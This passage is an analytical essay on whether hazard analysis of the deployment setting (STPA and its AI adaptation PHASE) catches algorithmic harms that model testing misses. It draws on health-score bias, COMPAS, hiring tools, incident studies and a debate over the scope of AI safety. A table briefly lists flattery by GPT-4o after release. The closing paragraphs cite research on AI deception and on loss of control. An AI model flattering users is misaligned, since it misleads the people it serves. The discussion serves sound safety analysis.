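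Hedden and Raghavan's strongest argument for using a variety of screening tools is that independent judgements together contain more information than any one of them. They suggest combining many algorithms into one score, which could preserve that information while leaving a single system to inspect, though they doubt whether this is practical. Every employer would still see the same score for each applicant. Employers could find some of the people it underrates by letting a random sample of applicants past the first stage, as Bana recommends, and tracking how they do.

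## Whether modelling the setting reveals failures that testing the algorithm misses

An employer could test a screening tool thoroughly and never learn that other employers had bought the same one. Yet for an applicant whom the tool underrates, those other purchases make the difference between one rejection and many. Failures of this kind have led some researchers to argue that developers should model the setting as well as test the algorithm. The argument has three steps:

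1. A test runs the algorithm on some inputs and compares its outputs with a standard.
2. Some harms depend on what people and institutions do with the outputs.
3. Analysts can search a model of that interaction, even a rough one, for harmful states before anyone uses the system.

The result of a test depends only on the algorithm, so it is the same whether the algorithm will be used in a setting where it is nearly harmless or one where it is ruinous. The model that predicted missed rent payments had a 12 percent error rate whether a county office used it to offer tenants help or landlords used it to refuse lease renewals, and adding more test cases would not have revealed the difference in harm.

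Testing and modelling overlap in practice, because testers have to choose what to compare an algorithm's output with. Comparing the health algorithm's scores with patients' costs showed almost nothing wrong, but comparing them with patients' illness exposed the bias. A tester would see a reason to make the second comparison only if they doubted that spending reflects need, and that doubt is a simple model of the setting.

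The third step is the weakest. Suppose an analyst describes a hospital's care programme with three statements, each true or false: the score predicts costs, equally ill patients receive unequal care, and doctors leave the scores uncorrected. There are eight combinations, and the programme puts one group at a disadvantage only when all three are true. Listing the combinations shows that changing any one statement would prevent the harm. But an analyst who never thought of unequal care would list only four combinations and find nothing wrong.

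### System-theoretic process analysis

Safety engineers have a procedure that helps them decide what to include in a model of the setting. Their older methods, from the 1940s, trace an accident back through a chain of broken parts and human errors. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control instead, because a complex system can fail while every part works as specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

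Leveson and John Thomas turned this idea into system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers now use in aviation and other dangerous industries. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps. The hospital programme that ranked patients by predicted cost shows how they work.

The analyst first names the losses, which are anything the people involved value and could lose. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, counts fairness and reputation among them. In the hospital, a sick patient could get worse for lack of help, or one group could receive less help than another with the same need. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to a loss. An example is a programme that one group's patients can enter only if they are sicker than everyone else. The hazard exists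 even if, by luck, nobody outside the programme has had a crisis yet.

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. A simplified diagram for the hospital might have four controllers.

| Controller | What it decides | Information that returns |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | What the score predicts | Insurance claims |
| Hospital managers | The thresholds for referral | Enrolment numbers and total costs |
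| Scoring software | Which patients to refer | The next year's claims |
| Doctors | Which referred patients to enrol | The health of patients they see |

In this diagram, the people who choose the label and the thresholds never learn how sick the patients below the thresholds are. Each controller has a "process model", a set of beliefs about what it controls. The software company's process model includes the belief that spending reflects need.

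Third, the analyst asks how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, and for the software's referrals they might be:

- **Missing:** the software does not refer a patient who is very ill but has low bills.
- **Harmful:** it refers a patient whom the programme cannot help, and who takes someone else's place.
- **Badly timed:** it refers a patient only after an expensive emergency that earlier help might have prevented.
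- **Too short:** it stops recommending a patient whose bills fell because the programme was working.

Finally, the analyst traces the causes. A very ill patient might have low bills because of a lack of transport, distrust of doctors or worse treatment. The company would not notice, because it receives claims but no independent measure of health. The analyst then turns this finding into a requirement, for example that equally ill patients must have the same chance of referral whatever their group. The yearly check of enrolled patients' health suggested earlier would help show whether the programme meets this requirement.

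This exercise is much easier for someone who already knows the answer. Kroll and colleagues write that the tool's developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy concealed it. STPA would have made them ask how a sick patient could have low bills, but it could not have guaranteed a good answer. STPA also produces no numbers, so someone had to examine the records to learn how much sicker Black patients at the threshold were.

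### Adapting the method to AI

Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). Analysts draw the boundary around the process of building or using a system, not around the model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns. The losses they consider include injustice and loss of privacy. They also look for hazards that appear when retraining or a new use outpaces existing safeguards.

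Who is in control can also change. Doctors normally treat a medical alarm as advice, but if their hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm in effect controls what they do. An analyst who assumed from the start that doctors were in control could miss this change.

The researchers tried the method on three systems: an early warning of sepsis in premature babies, automatic insulin dosing for people with diabetes, and image generators that film-makers use for storyboards. One hazard of the sepsis warning was that a doctor who trusted it too much or misunderstood it could make a wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues point out that this hazard could remain even if the model passed tests of accuracy and fairness. The Dutch hospital developing the system was still running it in the background, without doctors using it for diagnosis, so the analysis could still influence how it was introduced.

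The analysis of the image generators identified 47 unsafe actions: 22 in preparing the training data, 16 in combining several models into a product, and 9 in using it. Many involved coordination between teams. In one scenario, a safety team with too many reviews sends its requirements late, so the product team launches with filter settings chosen for another purpose. Testing the image model alone would not reveal this problem, and testing the finished product might show that the filters worked badly without showing why.

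The evidence that PHASE works is thin. Its lead author carried out the three analyses, and colleagues and outside experts checked them. The researchers also taught an early version to graduate students and used their feedback to improve the instructions. The researchers did not compare PHASE with another method or check whether the hazards they identified later caused harm. The study therefore shows that people can apply STPA to AI, but not that they find more failures by doing so.

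PHASE's worked example on COMPAS shows how much the hazards found depend on the analyst. It lists eight, including a judge who misunderstands the score and training data that leave out some racial groups. None is specifically about unequal false positive rates or the difference between rearrest and reoffending, although a general entry about poor-quality data could cover the second. Those were two of the main problems in the real dispute, though the example is a deliberately simple teaching exercise.

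A pilot at Google gives more encouraging evidence for STPA itself, though on a different kind of problem. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers worked part-time for five months to find weaknesses that could make a service unreliable. Google concluded that fixing the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but this is the company's own judgement in hindsight. Outages are also easier to recognise than discrimination, because everyone involved agrees that they are failures.

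A better test would use past cases that the participants do not know. Organisers could give one group of analysts a system's pre-launch documents and ask them to use PHASE, while another group spent the same time designing ordinary tests. Counting the failures each group anticipated and its false alarms would show whether the extra work was worthwhile.

STPA is also poorly suited to some settings. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits a hospital's rules better than informal influence between colleagues. Algorithmic monoculture, in which employers separately choose the same vendor, is also difficult to analyse this way. An analysis of one employer would miss the problem, and an analysis of the whole market would mainly show that no one directs the employers' choices.

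### What incident reports show about causes

Two studies of reported incidents suggest that most harms do not come from defects in models, at least among incidents that reach the news. This strengthens the case for modelling the setting.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. It assigns each incident the single failure mode most directly involved in the harm.

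| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How organisations and people deployed or used the system | 779 | 59% |
| Deliberate or improper misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and allowed each incident to have several failure modes. Problems in how the system was used contributed to 301 incidents (60 percent), problems in development and evaluation to 118, and problems in design to 112. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

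In both studies, most failures fall outside the model, but the shares depend on how the researchers defined the categories. Jiao and colleagues' largest category includes 146 cases of overreliance or of products that misleadingly seem human. A company can change how human its chatbot seems, so one could reasonably count these cases as failures of the product. Grouping them with the model failures would reduce the largest category's share to 48 percent and raise the model's to 26 percent. The two people who classified each incident also agreed only moderately on failure modes, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

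Assigning one main cause can also hide a joint failure. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues recorded an unreliable model as the main failure, but they add that the error was ordinary and the harm became severe because nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded. Either a correct detection or a human check would have prevented the harm.

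Testing can also reveal failures whose cause lies outside the model. In 2023 Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study classifies this as a failure of deployment, but a tester who posed as a 13-year-old could have found it. In a case of misuse in Almendralejo, Spain, students used a "nudification" app to make sexual images of their classmates. The problem there was the decision to offer the app without restrictions, since it was clear what such an app does without testing it or modelling the setting.

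The studies are least informative about the classifiers that account for most of the evidence on racial bias. The most common failure in Li and colleagues' data was malicious use, which occurred in 198 incidents, many involving faked images or voices. They contrast this with an earlier study of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, in which most harm was not malicious and usually affected the person dealing directly with the system.

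News reports also favour sudden events, so a feedback loop that shifts patrols over several years, or a score that leaves some patients out of a programme, may never be recorded as an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn about the causes of incidents, although the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious ones. Better reports would still need to be analysed, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) considers the analysis of AI incidents still "nascent".

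### How known failures came to light

The cases in the preceding sections offer another test of the argument because people discovered the problems in different ways. The cases are well documented, but they are not a random sample.

| Failure | What revealed it | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Health costs as a proxy for need | Audit by researchers | Strong |
| Unequal error rates in COMPAS | Audit by journalists | Strong |
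| Weak sepsis alarm | Test on hospital records | Strong |
| Racial disparities in hiring games | Audit by researchers | Strong |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scandal and official inquiries | Strong |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Its behaviour after release | Strong |
| Feedback in police patrols | Mathematical model and simulation | Partial |
| Fairness rules that lower credit scores | Mathematical model | None yet |
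| Better hiring tool that leaves firms worse off | Mathematical model | None yet |

In these cases, no model of the setting revealed, before deployment, a harm that later evidence confirmed. Of the six failures with strong evidence, audits revealed three and a test on hospital records revealed a fourth, all after the system was in use. Mathematical models mainly identified failures that nobody has yet measured in practice. Even the models of predictive policing came years after PredPol started in 2012. Researchers published the Oakland simulation in 2016 and the urn model in 2017.

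This is a poor record for prediction, but it does not show that modelling fails. Few organisations seem to have tried it before launch, and when a developer foresees a problem and fixes it, there is no public failure to study. Failures that develop slowly are also hard to confirm, and the Los Angeles patrol trial could easily have missed one.

The success of the audits also supports part of the argument for modelling the setting. The vendor of the hiring games had already tested its models for unequal results, but researchers found the disparities by examining real applications one position at a time. Both this audit and the comparison of health scores with illness required some idea of where harm would occur. The auditors used this informal model of the setting to decide what to measure, then checked it against data.

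Kroll and colleagues add another explanation for late discoveries, which is that people often knew about the danger before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* but did not act on it. Engineers repeatedly warned before the *Challenger* launch that cold weather raised the risk of failure, but managers under pressure went ahead. British police forces similarly lobbied to keep a face recognition setting that they knew was biased. A better model of the setting would not have helped in either case, because people with the power to act already had the warning.

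### Abstraction traps

Some critics object to the attempt to put society into a model at all. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps", mistakes that researchers make when they simplify a social problem so that a computer can handle it:

- **Framing:** leaving out part of the system on which fairness depends, such as the judge who reads a score.
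- **Portability:** assuming that a tool made for one setting will work in another.
- **Formalism:** treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a contested idea such as fairness.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- **Solutionism:** failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

The framing and ripple effect traps are reasons to model more of the setting. A diagram that includes the judge avoids the first, and a model of how people respond to predictions addresses part of the second. Modellers can still fall into the other traps. A hospital could copy another hospital's hazard analysis without noticing that its own doctors work differently, or analyse every detail of a risk score without asking whether it should hire more nurses instead.

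Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, warn that researchers can become skilled at avoiding these traps while putting off the social problem itself. For example, researchers might answer a reviewer's complaint about framing by adding a variable for "trust in doctors" without talking to any patients. This criticism is fair when researchers build a model alone, but it applies less to STPA, which begins with what the people affected could lose, provided that the analysts ask those people.

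### Goals that people dispute

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics cannot settle what a system is for. They distinguish uncertainty, in which an answer exists but nobody knows it yet, from indeterminacy, in which people have not agreed on what would make an answer correct. More data can reduce uncertainty about how many patients a programme will keep out of hospital, but whom the programme should serve is indeterminate until somebody chooses between the sickest patients, those who would benefit most and those whose care costs the most.

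They see three limits in formal approaches. A formal description always leaves something out, so people have to organise around the gaps. It fixes the goal at the start, although people may change their minds about the goal as they see the system at work. It also does not easily accommodate the range of values held by different peoples and cultures. They propose giving those affected ways to object throughout a system's life, and treating dissent as a sign that the design may be wrong.

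They are right that modelling cannot determine which goal to choose, but it can help people compare the options. For example, the experiment with different labels for the health algorithm measured how each label changed the racial balance of the top-ranked patients and their share of costs. Those figures don't establish which label is better, but a hospital board that had seen them would make a more informed choice. Dissent also has limits, because a patient whom the software never refers may not know that there is anything to object to.

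### Numbers that nobody has measured

A model of the setting needs facts that organisations rarely have, such as how strongly borrowers respond to interest rates. Small differences in these facts can change the answer a great deal. Take the earlier example of a bank whose predictions raised defaults from 10 percent, but let each point of predicted risk add *b* points instead of half a point. Repeated retraining then leads to a default rate of

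10% / (1 − *b*)

Defaults settle at about 14 percent when *b* is 0.3 and at about 33 percent when *b* is 0.7. If the bank knows only that *b* lies between these values, it cannot tell whether its model raises defaults modestly or more than triples them.

The formula is still useful for deciding what to measure, because it shows that *b* matters far more than a slightly better prediction and that any positive value of *b* does some harm. The bank could estimate *b* by varying interest rates at random for a small group. STPA avoids this difficulty because it uses no such numbers, but it therefore gives a manager no basis for choosing which of 47 unsafe actions to fix first.

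De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, doubt that such estimates apply in other settings, because a deployed model depends on the organisation and the moment. They also criticise research on performative prediction for treating the effects of predictions as a technical problem to solve, when they should prompt continuous attention from the institution. They argue that an organisation should judge a system by comparing its effects with those of the organisation's previous practice. In a project they describe, which aimed to reduce jail detention, evaluators compared the model with the courts' existing priority rule. The model led to a smaller and more equitable jail population.

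That comparison is more practical than a search for the best possible model, but it usually comes after deployment. A system can also pass it easily when current practice is very unfair. A hazard analysis can help an organisation avoid the worst mistakes before a trial, and the trial can then replace guesses made in the analysis with measurements.

### Models that make a bad project look safe

Organisations can also use a completed analysis as an excuse to carry on as before. Kroll and colleagues warn against risk-reduction "rituals" that nobody has shown to make anything safer. In their example, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed how vulnerable the bank was to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and used the revised version to justify carrying on. About two and a half years later, rising rates forced it to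 sell bonds at a loss, which set off a run and the bank's collapse.

A repair suggested by a model can also address a narrower objection than the one people have. For example, filtering crime records can stop a feedback loop in patrols, and a police department might then present its forecasts as fair, even if residents object to heavy policing in any form.

Appointing a critic does not solve the problem either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when the team knew the dissent was not genuine. They argue that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Most usefully, an organisation can agree beforehand which findings will stop a project, so that managers do not reopen the question when the answer is inconvenient. A hospital could decide before launch that it will suspend a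 score if patients in one group have to be sicker than others to qualify. It would then be harder to carry out the analysis only for show, though a determined management could still change the rule.

### Whether these harms belong to AI safety

Researchers also disagree about whether AI safety should include such harms. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares three fields that model different parts of the world. AI safety aims to build systems that learn what people want, fair machine learning expresses standards of fair distribution mathematically, and research on human-in-the-loop autonomy aims to keep machines under control around people. A biased health score falls mainly under fair machine learning, although patients overlooked because of it might well consider it unsafe.

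Kroll and colleagues reject this division. They treat safety as a property of a whole working system and count the health algorithm as a safety failure. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" itself or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions distract from systems already in use.

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that safety is impossible while AI research leaves anti-Black racism unaddressed. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

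Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions. They defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, and normally counted social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore added a check that did not depend on these categories, and found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described the racial harm as a safety problem. An abstract may omit something the paper discusses, so these counts show what researchers choose to emphasise. The counts cannot establish Silva and Oduro's further claim that the omission stems from the field's intellectual roots in eugenics.

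The same data show that safety researchers rarely study a model's setting. About 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4 percent audited one. Both were more common in ethics papers but still rare, at 4.8 and 4.9 percent.

Some safety measures cause racial harm. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. The researchers had presented these findings as ethics, but the findings also seem to belong to safety research. If a filter blocks harmless messages because of their dialect, the people who built it for safety have caused the harm, and they will find it only if they test the filter on the people who use it.

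Others prioritise risks from more advanced systems. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers the possibility that AI will surpass and replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Extinction would be permanent and affect everyone, so preventing it deserves serious work even if its probability is fairly low. But how to divide effort also depends on how likely the disaster is and how much further research would reduce the danger. Discrimination can still be a safety problem, just as cabin injuries are part of aviation safety even though planes can crash.

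Kroll and colleagues' dismissal of hypothetical systems is also hard to reconcile with their own lessons. Engineers use hazard analysis to examine systems before they exist, and the paper lists limited imagination as one reason organisations underestimate risk. The gravest dangers have also dominated published safety research less than the dispute suggests. Silva and Oduro counted only 28 papers on controlling AI systems, deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. That figure understates the interest in advanced systems, since the same interest leads many researchers to study interpretability or alignment, but it shows that both sides can point to neglected work.

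Both sides can also use the same method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to the risk of people losing control of AI, and points out that each AI could work exactly as trained and still create a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed what the deployed model can do. As in the hospital, meeting that requirement depends on information reaching the people who set the rules. Here, they need to know what the model can currently do.
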